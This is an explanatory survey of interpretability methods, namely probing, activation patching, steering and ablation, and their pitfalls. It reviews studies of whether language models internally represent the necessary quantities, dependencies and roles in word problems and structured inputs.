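# Whether language models build and use internal representations of the questions they are working on

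## What it means to represent a question, and how it is tested

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. When someone types a question, the model turns the words into long lists of numbers, does arithmetic on those lists, and produces an answer one word or part of a word at a time. The intermediate numbers result from training on enormous amounts of text, and nobody chooses them by hand. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such systems, want to know whether these numbers form an organised account of the question, with its elements, their relations, the thing asked for and the steps needed to find it. They also want to know whether the answer depends on that account.

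*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces research on the internal states of neural networks back to the 1980s and 1990s, when Jeffrey Elman, for example, followed the states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers catalogued many kinds of grammatical and other information that they could extract from such states. The survey stresses that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of this information.

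Psychologists have asked a similar question about human readers. In *Strategies of Discourse Comprehension* (1983), Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch distinguished a reader's memory of a text's wording and understanding of its individual statements from a situation model, a mental account of what the text describes. Someone who reads that Anna carried her cup from the kitchen to the study knows that the cup is no longer in the kitchen, without being told so. In *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (1998), Rolf Zwaan and Gabriel Radvansky reviewed evidence that readers keep track of time, place, causes, goals and characters, and update the model as these change.

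Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues argued in *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension* (2002) that people often understand a sentence only well enough for their purpose at the time. After reading "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", many people correctly report that the baby played in the crib but also wrongly report that Anna dressed the baby. The grammar allows only that Anna dressed herself, and no single consistent reading yields both answers. A language model that represents a sentence incompletely may therefore be failing to meet a standard that ordinary readers also fail to meet.

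### How a transformer reads a prompt

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each vector then passes through a series of processing steps called layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied model, has twelve layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers. Current models are far larger but have much the same structure.

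In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from other tokens' hidden states into each token's hidden state, with weights that the model computes afresh for every prompt. Then a small network, the MLP, transforms each token's hidden state separately. Both operations add their results to the existing hidden state, making it a running total that researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

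In language models with causal attention, a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and earlier ones. In a prompt that begins "Ben had two apples", the hidden states for "two" are identical whether the next sentence asks about Ben, the apples or the weather. If a story comes before the question, the story's hidden states can't reflect the question. A human reader could reread the story with the question in mind, but the model has to combine the two at the question's tokens or later, using the hidden states it already computed for the story.

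Depth imposes a further limit. Attention in the fifth layer draws only on the hidden states that enter that layer, so the fifth layer at one token cannot use a result that the model worked out in the twentieth layer at the previous token. A chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model produces before its final answer, helps with both limits because each of its tokens is a new position that starts at the first layer and can draw on the whole prompt.

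### Why right answers do not settle the matter

A program that subtracts the smaller number from the larger whenever it finds the word "left" can correctly answer "Ben had five apples and gave two away. How many are left?" without representing Ben, giving or apples. Such shortcuts can score fairly well. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that on the easiest rules in its test with invented maps, guessing at random among neighbours already seen would give the right answer between about a third and half of the time. Famous puzzles raise another difficulty because they circulate with their solutions, and a model trained on the solution can reproduce it without working anything out.

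Wrong answers are also inconclusive, because a model may have the right information and fail to use it. Reading the chain of thought is not enough either. In the interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said that this text is worth examining but is another output of the network, and that studies have found it does not wholly reflect the processing that produced it. He said much of his field comes down to two questions about a network, what it knows and what it uses.

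### Four claims of rising strength

Two questions are not enough. If someone claims that a model given the text "Anna has three apples and Ben has five" represents how many apples Ben has, the claim could mean any of four things.

At minimum, representing the number could mean that it is decodable, so that an experimenter can work it out from the hidden states. This is a low bar, since the prompt contains the number, and so does any set of vectors from which one could reconstruct the prompt. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, treats this as the most permissive sense of "representation", in which a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The format of the information also matters. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but in such a tangled form that the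 brain must process them much further before it can act on that information. Researchers therefore tend to count information as more readily available when a simple weighted sum can extract it.

A stronger claim is that the information is structured, meaning that an experimenter can change one part without changing the rest. For example, the experimenter should be able to change Ben's five to a six without changing Anna's three or the fact that these are apples. If a hidden state had one arbitrary code for each complete sentence, a decoder could recover Ben's number, but the experimenter could not change that number alone.

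The model uses the information if changing it changes the output in the way we would expect from the new content. For example, if five is replaced with six, the model answers "six". Lepori and colleagues call a representation "deployable" for a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and "inert" if it is decodable but plays no such role. The same representation can be deployable for one prompt and inert for another.

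The most demanding claim is that the information is flexibly usable, meaning that it is available for a task other than the one that gave rise to it. Lepori and colleagues call this "flexibly deployable", and in their experiments models often encoded an invented map without being able to use it for a new purpose. Baker and colleagues call a representation "usable" if it has relevant content in a convenient format, even if nothing ever uses it, whereas flexible use in Lepori and colleagues' sense has to show up in what the model does.

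The claims are ordered by how much each implies about the model, but a later claim can hold without every earlier one. For example, a representation could be used without being structured if a single code for a whole sentence, with no separate parts, led the model to the right answer.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three conditions for representation, common in the philosophy of cognitive science, into tests for language models. The hidden states must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for a hidden state to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, without claiming that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

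Harding's test for use requires more than showing that an intervention damages the model's output. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If the experimenter removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the two verbs should each get about 50%. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would also spoil the answer, but it would mean the intervention had changed tense and left number intact. Harding therefore also requires the intervention to leave other properties unchanged, which is close to the claim of structure.

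Misrepresentation matters to her because it explains failures. BERT, an older model whose attention runs in both directions, might wrongly judge "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could test this by correcting the hidden state to mark "waltzes" as a noun, changing nothing else, and checking whether the judgement improves. The information a state carries cannot explain such a failure by itself. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. The person reaches the wrong way, even though their internal states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

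*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes this third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own, so the criteria for diagnosing representations need not include misrepresentation. It also argues that a general account should not tie representation to a particular task, as Harding's does. The disagreement over error matters little for experiments on questions, since correcting a hidden state and seeing a wrong answer become right is good evidence of use on either view. The objection about tasks matters more, because a representation could meet all of Harding's conditions on one task and be useless for any other. Flexible use therefore needs its own test.

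### Four tools and a two-number example

Suppose each of a model's hidden states had only two numbers. The last token's hidden state is (2, 1) after "The keys to the cabinet" and (0, 1) after "The key to the cabinet". The model must continue the first phrase with "are" and the second with "is".

A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains to read a property from a model's hidden states while the model stays fixed. Here the property is whether the subject is plural. Training on many labelled examples gives the probe the weights (1, −1). For the first prompt, the probe multiplies each hidden-state value by its weight and adds the results, which gives a score of 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts this to a probability of about 0.73 that the subject is plural. For the second prompt, the score is −1 and the probability is about 0.27. With a cut-off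 of 0.5, the probe classifies both prompts correctly, so the subject's grammatical number is decodable from the hidden states.

Activation patching replaces all or part of a hidden state with one from another input. The experimenter runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet", overwrites (2, 1) with (0, 1), and runs the later layers on the result. The probe now gives 0.27, but that follows from the arithmetic, so the test is whether the next word changes. Suppose the later layers compute their preference for "are" as the first number minus the second. The preference drops from 1 to −1 and the model switches to "is", which shows that it used the information. Suppose instead that the later layers use only the second number. The preference is 1 both before and after the patch, and the model still produces "are". The probe scored equally well in both cases, even though the model didn't use the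 information the probe found in the second.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the same procedure with realistic prompts. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the output of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's output with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

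In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen vector to the hidden state while the model runs, without a second prompt during the test. Adding (−1, 1) to (2, 1) gives (1, 2), with a probe score of −1, and the experimenter again checks whether the next word changes. In ablation, the experimenter removes a component of the hidden state to find out what the model can no longer do. Removing everything along the probe's direction turns (2, 1) into (1.5, 1.5), which gives a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5, favouring neither verb. Setting the first number to zero instead gives (0, 1), which is this model's hidden state for a singular subject. A careless ablation can therefore act as a patch, replacing information about the subject instead of just removing it.

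Other tools translate hidden states into words. One is the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

### How the tools mislead, and what helps

Because a probe is trained, it may learn to compute the property itself instead of finding it in the hidden states. The older check is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random, untrained weights. If it does equally well there, its accuracy can't be credited to the model's training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) added another check, using ELMo, an earlier language model, and the task of labelling each word's part of speech. Its control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the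 real task and 71.2% on the control task. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised these figures to 97.3% and 92.8%, so the extra capacity mostly helped it memorise.

Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse a conclusion about which layer better represents parts of speech. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

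*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving a word the same label in every sentence, when a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. The best possible solution to a control task is therefore a simple lookup table, and the task may have little in common with real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the hidden states came from a randomly initialised model. This means the control score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, although it was meant to reflect only the probe. Selectivity is best treated as a useful comparison rather than a clean measurement of how much a probe has contributed.

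More recent work designs the control around the shortcut that a probe is most likely to exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes had to distinguish hidden states from which a question "recovers" from those that fail. The obvious shortcut was to use a hidden state's position in the chain of thought, so one control shuffled the labels among hidden states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat that control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. Another way to limit what a probe can learn is to do almost no training. Each probe in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) is the difference between the average hidden states of two contrasting sets of prompts, computed on material separate from the test. Even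 these probes need to be compared with random labels and random directions. No such control can show that the model uses what a probe has found, as the two-number example shows.

A subtler fault of patching is that a patch may act through a route the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, forms three hidden numbers (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second, which equals x. The output normally comes entirely from the third number, because the first has no effect on it and the second, which could affect it, is always zero.

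When the network is given 3, its hidden numbers are (3, 0, 3). Replacing the third number with its value from a run on 7 changes the output to 7, as it should. But patching from the same run along a direction that mixes the first and second numbers equally has the same effect. The hidden numbers become (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. This patch succeeds even though neither of the numbers it changes contributes to the output in ordinary operation. The two runs differ in the first number, which has no connection to the output, and the patch carries part of that difference into the second, which does have a connection but is normally zero.

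The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to somebody, the model adds "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Makelov and colleagues searched by computer for a single direction that encodes which name came first, and found one inside an MLP. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, but patching the MLP's entire output instead strengthened that preference by 8%. After they deleted the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, its effect shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, which was 140.7% before the same deletion and 127.5% after it. An effect above 100% means that the model on average comes to prefer the wrong name.

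The same comparisons can guard against this illusion. A patch along a chosen direction can be trusted if its effect remains after the disconnected parts are removed and is consistent with the effect of patching the whole component. Replacing a complete hidden state avoids the illusion but carries over everything in that state, so the two prompts must differ as little as possible apart from the property being tested.

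Steering has the same problems, and adding too large a vector creates another. Adding ten times the vector (−1, 1) to the activation (2, 1) gives (−8, 11), which may be unlike anything a real prompt produces. The model's output would then be poor evidence of how it normally works. A vector may also mix several concepts. Useful checks are comparing the effect with that of random vectors of the same length and testing whether the effect is specific and carries over to new prompts.

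The danger with ablation is a false negative. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) in which later components, dormant in ordinary runs, took over when the experimenters ablated an earlier one. Because the model still produces the answer, the ablated part looks unimportant even though it does the job in ordinary runs. An experimenter can hold later components at their values from the intact run to stop them compensating, or ablate the suspected backups at the same time. False positives also occur, when the ablation damages something else the task needs. Harding's "is" and "are" case guards against those.

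### Which causal claims the evidence supports

The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The scheme distinguishes association (does A go together with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (in this very case, would B have been different if A had been?). Evidence of one kind does not justify claims of the next. If a probe can predict from a hidden state whether a model will refuse a request, the hidden state and the refusal are associated, but some earlier state could influence both. Patching, steering and ablation are interventions.

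Researchers often conclude too much from a successful intervention. If patching a component changes the answer, the change was sufficient to shift the output, on average, over the prompts tested. Other components might have the same effect, so the experiment has not identified a unique mechanism, nor has it shown that the component was necessary. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as counterfactual, so testing it requires a decision about what to hold fixed. Researchers can rerun a language model on the same prompt with a single change, but whether a component counts as necessary still depends on whether they let the backup components respond. As a practical step, the paper endorses testing both whether restoring a component brings the behaviour back and whether corrupting it takes the behaviour away.

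In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That result depends heavily on how they coded the claims. They counted "encodes" as a counterfactual verb, but many researchers use it to mean only that a probe works. They attribute the result to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. That seems right, and it is a good reason to write "decodable" or "used", whichever the evidence supports.

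None of the four tools tests flexible use by itself. To test it, the experimenter has to give the model a second task that requires the same information, then check separately whether the information is still there and whether the new answer depends on it.

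## Which quantities the answer to a word problem needs

A word problem often contains more than its answer requires. If a text lists the apples, pears and eggs in a kitchen and asks how many pieces of fruit there are, the number of eggs doesn't matter. A solver that represents the question as well as the text has to separate the necessary quantities from the rest. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's hidden states make this distinction before the model writes the first line of its solution.

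### Problems built from a hidden graph

Existing collections of school math problems are poorly suited to this. GSM8K, a widely used one, has about 7,500 training problems, too few to train a model from scratch. If a model was trained on internet text, its training data may have included those problems or near copies of them. So Ye and colleagues wrote a program that generates new problems. It creates a graph of which quantities depend on which others, then writes a sentence for each quantity it has to specify, shuffles the sentences, and adds a question about one quantity.

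One of their easy examples is about two schools, Central High and Riverview High. Each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, and each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks. The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. The number of school daypacks in each film studio is 12 more than the sum of its messenger backpacks and Central High's film studios. Two more sentences describe Riverview High. The question is how many backpacks Central High has.

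All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning only the remainder after division by 23 counts. This keeps the numbers small, so that mistakes in long multiplication don't obscure mistakes in reasoning. Central High has 17 + 13 = 30 film studios, which becomes 7. Each studio has 12 + 13 + 7 = 32 school daypacks, which becomes 9, for a total of 9 + 13 = 22 backpacks. The answer is 7 × 22 = 154, which becomes 16. It doesn't depend on the sentences about Riverview High. No sentence gives the number of backpacks in a film studio, so the model must have learned that daypacks and messenger backpacks are both backpacks.

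The training solutions contain only necessary steps, in an order that works, with one operation at a time. The school example takes seven operations. Ye and colleagues trained the model, which is close to GPT-2 Small, from scratch on only these problems. One family of training problems went up to 15 operations and a harder one up to 21. There are at least 7 billion distinct solution patterns for problems with 15 operations and at least 90 trillion for those with 21, far too many for a model with about 100 million parameters to store. The test problems also used patterns that never occurred in training.

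In the easier family, a line-by-line check found the model's solutions fully correct for 99.3% of problems with 15 operations. Its training included no longer problems, but it still solved 92.0% of those with 20 operations and 77.9% of those with 23. Its correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary steps, with an average that rounds to 0.00 per solution. Ye and colleagues then made the test harder by drawing a new question for each finished problem, which changed the quantities needed and made the problems unlike those in training. On these problems, the average rose to at most 0.44 unnecessary quantities per correct solution.

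The model learned to be brief from its training solutions, but that doesn't explain how it knows what to leave out. The first line of the school solution defines the number of daypacks in a dance studio, which affects the answer only through a chain of up to four further quantities. To start there and skip Riverview High, the model needs some way to trace the question back through the text.

### Six properties of a quantity

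Ye and colleagues used six probes to look for traces of this process. A small problem of theirs shows what each probe tests: given X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, find Y. The shortest solution computes X and then Y. It doesn't need E, although E also depends on X.

| Property | Before the first step | After the model has written X = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the quantity necessary for the answer? | X and Y are, E is not | No change |
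| Does one quantity depend on another? | E and Y each depend on X | No change |
| Has the solution already computed it? | None | X |
| What is its value? | None yet | X is 5 |
| Could the next step compute it? | Only X | E and Y |
| Is it necessary and ready to compute? | Only X | Only Y |

The last two rows distinguish two abilities that a correct solution may not show separately. After finding X = 5, a solver that tracked only which quantities were ready to compute could just as easily compute E next.

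An ordinary probe reads one fixed property from a hidden state. Here the property concerns a quantity the experimenter names, and there are around 100,000 possible names. Ye and colleagues therefore cut the text off at a chosen point, add the name of a quantity between two special markers, and run the model on the result. A linear classifier reads the last layer's hidden state at the closing marker. Because the model was not trained on these markers, they also train a small change to the input vectors, limited to eight directions, and keep the rest of the model fixed. As a check, they train the same classifier and input change on a network with random weights, and accuracy is lower.

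When the question came at the end of the text, the probe for necessity was right for 99.8% of quantities in problems with 15 operations. Its accuracy fell to 98.7% at 20 operations and 94.7% at 23, where the model's solutions were also getting worse. When the question came at the start, the probe's accuracy was still 99.2% at 23 operations.

The dependency probe gave a less expected result. Ye and colleagues applied it at the end of the problem text, before any question indicated which quantities would matter. Most pairs of quantities are unrelated, so always predicting "no dependency" would be 83% accurate, and accuracy is more informative when measured separately for related and unrelated pairs. Among quantities that the later question would not need, the probe identified at least 99.2% of the true dependencies in the easier family. In the tiny problem, this would mean the model represents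 E's dependence on X even though the question doesn't need E.

Ye and colleagues describe working out the dependencies of unnecessary quantities as a skill beyond what the training data required, since the solutions never mention those quantities. Part of the explanation may be that when the question comes last, the hidden states for the problem can't depend on it, so working out every dependency in advance may help. This can't be the full explanation, because the probe still found about 98% of the true dependencies of unnecessary quantities in a version with the question first. Ye and colleagues also contrast the model with people, who they say usually work backwards from the question and often overlook what it doesn't need. They didn't test any people, so this claim is a hypothesis.

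### What the probe reads, and when

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has the full list of necessary quantities before it begins to write, but their method supports a weaker claim. The added name passes through all twelve layers and can draw on the hidden states of the whole problem, so the network may work out whether E is necessary only after someone adds the name "E". The comparison with random weights shows that training gave the network the ability to do this, but not that the network does it for every quantity when no one adds a name.

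Another experiment by Ye and colleagues fits that reading. They trained the necessity probe on each layer of a 20-layer model and sorted the necessary quantities by their distance from the one in the question. The early layers did well only on nearby quantities, while later layers could also identify those up to eight links away. The network seems to follow the dependencies back from the question layer by layer, which would make depth valuable. Consistent with this, a 20-layer model solved 87.4% of problems with 32 operations, while a 4-layer model with about twice as many parameters solved 27.3%. Both had trained on problems with at most 21 operations.

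Ye and colleagues examined the unnecessary quantities that the model computed in otherwise correct solutions to re-asked problems. Before the solution began, the necessity probe had usually misclassified these quantities as necessary. In the set made from problems with 15 operations, it correctly classed 105 of the 332 (31.6%) as unnecessary, whereas its accuracy over all quantities in these re-asked problems was 93.4%. In the harder family, its accuracy on needlessly computed quantities was between 17.1% and 23.6%.

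A probe can be highly accurate even if the model doesn't use the representation being probed. But if the model didn't use this one, there would be no reason for the probe to make errors on the same quantities that the model was about to compute needlessly. This match is also the kind of evidence Harding asks for because, on this reading, a wrong step results from a state that misrepresents the problem.

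The link between the probe marking E as necessary and the model writing a line about E is still only an association. If the network misreads a sentence in an early layer, that error could cause both separately, without the solution relying on what the probe reads. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change the hidden states so that E counts as necessary, leave everything else the same, and see whether the model then writes a line for E. Ye and colleagues did not run this experiment.

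The match is also looser for wrong answers. Ye and colleagues examined the first quantity in each incorrect solution that the model should not have computed at that point. For these quantities, the probe for "necessary and ready" was right only about half the time, against about 99% in general. The probe for "ready" was right 57% to 77% of the time, so in most cases the model computed the quantity even though the probe correctly indicated that it was not yet ready. These figures leave a large share of the errors unexplained by false internal judgements, which Ye and colleagues consider the main cause.

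### When pretrained models work out a value

Training a small model on a single kind of problem encourages it to develop machinery for that problem. Models trained on general text might work differently. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, December 2024) tested them on much barer problems, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After three worked examples, the model writes a chain of thought that copies out the equations and solves them in turn. A separate linear probe for each token, layer and letter predicts that letter's value. Probing doesn't add a name to the input or change it in any other way, so a probe's success can't come from extra processing triggered by probing.

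From the first results, Kudo and colleagues concluded that models solve the simple parts of a problem on first reading and leave the rest for the written steps. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the value of B could be decoded with 99.7% accuracy while the model was still reading the problem. For the value of A, which takes two steps to work out, accuracy was only 54.7% before the chain of thought and 100% during it.

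The third version of *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* reaches the opposite conclusion. Accuracy before the chain of thought is now 50.5% for B and 17.9% for A. The result probably changed because the new design excluded sums in the probes' training problems from the test problems, so that the probes could not do the arithmetic themselves. Only 110 additions and subtractions of two digits have a single-digit result, so each would appear about 90 times in 10,000 training problems. A probe could learn that the combination "2, +, 3" goes with 5, even if the model had stored only the 2, the plus sign and the 3. Under the stricter rule, the probe has to recognise a 5 that comes from a sum it was not trained on.

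Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) published the study under a new title, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They report that none of the nine models had derived the answer by the end of the problem. For B, accuracy ranged from 28.9% in Mistral-Nemo to 67.4% in Qwen2.5-32B before the chain of thought, and rose above 95% in every model during it.

The conclusion is well founded for A but slightly too strong for B, since 67.4% is far above the 10% that guessing among ten digits would give. The hidden states at that point evidently contain some information about the result, perhaps its approximate size. The stricter test may also miss a value that a model stores in a different form for each sum.

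Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching in Qwen2.5-7B, replacing some of the model's internal states with those from a problem with different numbers while keeping the written chain of thought fixed. Patching the states for "B = 2 + 3" in the problem text had almost no effect on the value the model gave for B in its chain, but patching the states for the copy of that sum in the chain changed the value. Later steps also depended on the most recent line that stated the relevant number. In some other model families, the problem text still had a weak influence.

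Because the chain was fixed in this experiment, the problem text could not affect the answer by changing what the model wrote in the chain, as it normally can. The first version included a test in which the model wrote its chain freely, and in that test, patching the states from which the probe could read B always changed the final answer. The two findings are compatible because a patch on the problem text carries over the digits along with any result, and the model may copy the new digits into its chain and add them there. When the first version combined a patched problem with an unpatched chain, the final answer always followed the chain.

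Pretrained models can do much of this arithmetic internally, without writing the steps down. When Kudo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer with no intermediate steps, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 99.5% when it wrote only the result of each step. But when models can write out steps, they seem to do most of the arithmetic as they write rather than beforehand.

This conflicts less with the synthetic study than it may seem, because Ye and colleagues found early traces of how the quantities relate to each other, while Kudo and colleagues looked for the values themselves. A solver can know that Y requires X long before working out that X is 5. In the small model too, the "value" probe returns a number only for quantities that the solution has already computed.

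### Dependencies in ordinary word problems

Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, looked for relations of this kind in pretrained models. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop, like the dependency graphs behind the synthetic problems. For GSM8K, whose problems come with worked solutions in plain English, they used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to extract the graphs. One problem states that Ernesto is 11 and that in three years Jayden will be half Ernesto's age, and asks how old Jayden is now. In its graph, "Ernesto is 11 years old now" leads to "In 3 years, Ernesto will be 14 years old". That and the statement that Jayden will be half Ernesto's age lead to "In 3 years, Jayden will be 7 years old", which leads to the answer, 4.

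Zhong and colleagues gave the model the problem followed by one statement from the graph, and averaged the hidden states over the statement's tokens. One linear probe estimated how far along the reasoning a statement was, a second estimated how many steps separated two statements, and a third predicted whether one led directly to the other. In Qwen3-14B, all three worked best in the middle layers. They did better than probes given the statement without the problem and a classifier that used only word counts. With shuffled labels, they failed almost entirely. Results were broadly similar in other models.

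These controls make it unlikely that the probes succeeded through vocabulary or memorisation alone, but the probes could have used another shortcut. Statements early in the graph tend to repeat the problem text, whereas later ones contain numbers that aren't in it, and a model's hidden states could reflect that difference without representing the reasoning. The method also gives the model each intermediate result in words, so it can show that the model places "Jayden will be 7" correctly after reading it, but not that the model had anticipated this step.

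Zhong and colleagues then tested an intervention on logic problems, which typically list facts and rules about several people and ask whether a statement such as "Fiona is nice" follows. They stopped Qwen3-4B after 384 tokens of reasoning and found the places where it had mentioned parts of the proof. They slightly shifted the hidden states there to bring the probes' readings closer to the correct graph, then let the model continue. Of 363 continuations of reasoning that had originally gone wrong, 63 reached the right answer with the shift, compared with 47 without it. Two further shifts later in the reasoning raised the number to 73. The intervention hardly affected reasoning that had originally succeeded.

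The gain from 13% to 20% of the failed cases suggests that the model uses something close to what the probes measure. But steering was compared only with no steering. Random shifts of the same size might also lead a model to abandon a failing line of reasoning, and without that control it's unclear how much of the gain depends on the graph. The shifts also relied on the correct proof, which the model did not have.

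### Details that the answer does not need

The GSM8K graphs can't show whether pretrained models separate necessary from unnecessary quantities, because GPT-5 mini was instructed to include only the statements that the solution requires. An irrelevant sentence about Ernesto's sister would not be in the graph, so no probe would test for it.

Kudo and colleagues did include an irrelevant detail in one set of problems, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ?", where finding A doesn't require C. In Qwen2.5-7B, the value of C could be decoded with at most 43.7% accuracy at any point, while accuracy for B reached 100%. They suggest that the model may save effort by working out only the values the answer requires.

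Their figures suggest a simpler explanation. Before the chain of thought began, accuracy was similar for B (47.7%) and C (43.7%), as it was in Qwen2.5-32B (62.8% and 64.4%). Accuracy becomes higher for B only when the model writes out the sum, which it never does for C. So the model treats the two differently in what it writes, but these probes give no sign that it had separated them while reading. The probes test only for values, though, and a model could mark C as irrelevant without computing anything. A necessity probe like that of Ye and colleagues would be the natural test of this, but neither study of pretrained models includes one.

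The setting is also easy. The worked examples in the prompt all had the same form, with the irrelevant sum in the same place, so the model could learn which sum to ignore. But replacing them with 50 examples of mixed form barely changed the probe results. Irrelevant remarks in ordinary prose are harder to recognise, since they can share names, objects and units with the relevant parts.

Of these experiments, the re-asked problems of Ye and colleagues come closest to a test with altered details, because they ask a new question about the same text and so change which quantities are necessary. On these problems, their small model began to compute quantities it didn't need. Ye and colleagues saw similar needless steps in the written solutions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose hidden states they could not examine. Kudo, Zhong and their colleagues examined the hidden states of pretrained models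 from 2024 and 2025 with at most 34 billion parameters. These experiments don't show how the leading models of 2026 handle an added or altered detail, or whether their hidden states mark it as irrelevant.

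## Which element stands in which role in sentences, sums and code

A model needs to know which role each number plays in a question, because 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 contain the same numbers but have different answers. Likewise, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words. Suppose a model had one vector for each word and represented a sentence by adding them up. Both sentences would have the same total, because order doesn't affect a sum, and nothing later in the model could recover who chased whom. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network, usually the brain, keeps track of which element goes with which position or property.

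A language model could use a separate vector for each word in each role, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, think models are unlikely to do this because it would require so many vectors. They test an idea that needs fewer vectors, which co-author Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987.

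### A formula for elements and their positions

Smolensky's tensor product representation treats a structure as a set of elements, called fillers, each paired with a position, called its role. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. Every filler and every role has its own vector. Each pair is encoded as the tensor product of its two vectors, which is a table of every number in the first multiplied by every number in the second. For example, (2, 5) and (1, 3) give a table with the rows (2, 6) and (5, 15). The sum of the tables for all the pairs encodes the whole structure.

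McCoy and colleagues then multiply the result by a matrix W and add a vector b, which stretches, rotates and shifts it and makes it the same size as the network's own vectors:

encoding = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product.

In the simplest example, A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3. The first position has the role vector (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1). In CA, C contributes 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0) and A contributes 1 × (0, 1) = (0, 1), so the encoding is their sum, (3, 1). The encoding of AC is (1, 3). Adding the letters' values without role vectors would give 4 for both.

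W and b can make this structure hard to see. If W replaces the two numbers with their sum and difference, CA becomes [4, 2] and AC becomes [4, −2], so neither number stands for a single letter. But half the total of the two new numbers still gives the first letter, which is 3 for CA and 1 for AC. A calculation of this kind can recover each filler exactly if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others and W loses no information.

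### Fitting the formula to a network

A probe reads one property from a hidden state, whereas McCoy and colleagues use their method, DISCOVER, to try to rebuild the whole vector from the formula. Their running example is a small network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder compresses the list into a single vector, and its decoder writes the reversed list from that vector. They trained ten copies, and all reached 100% accuracy on new lists.

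To apply DISCOVER, the researchers first choose a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about what counts as a position. In the list Q M Z C, M's role could be second from the left, third from the right, both together, or "between Q and Z". They then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the encoder's vectors for 50,000 training lists. To test the result, they give the decoder the formula's vectors for new lists and count how often it still writes the complete correct answer.

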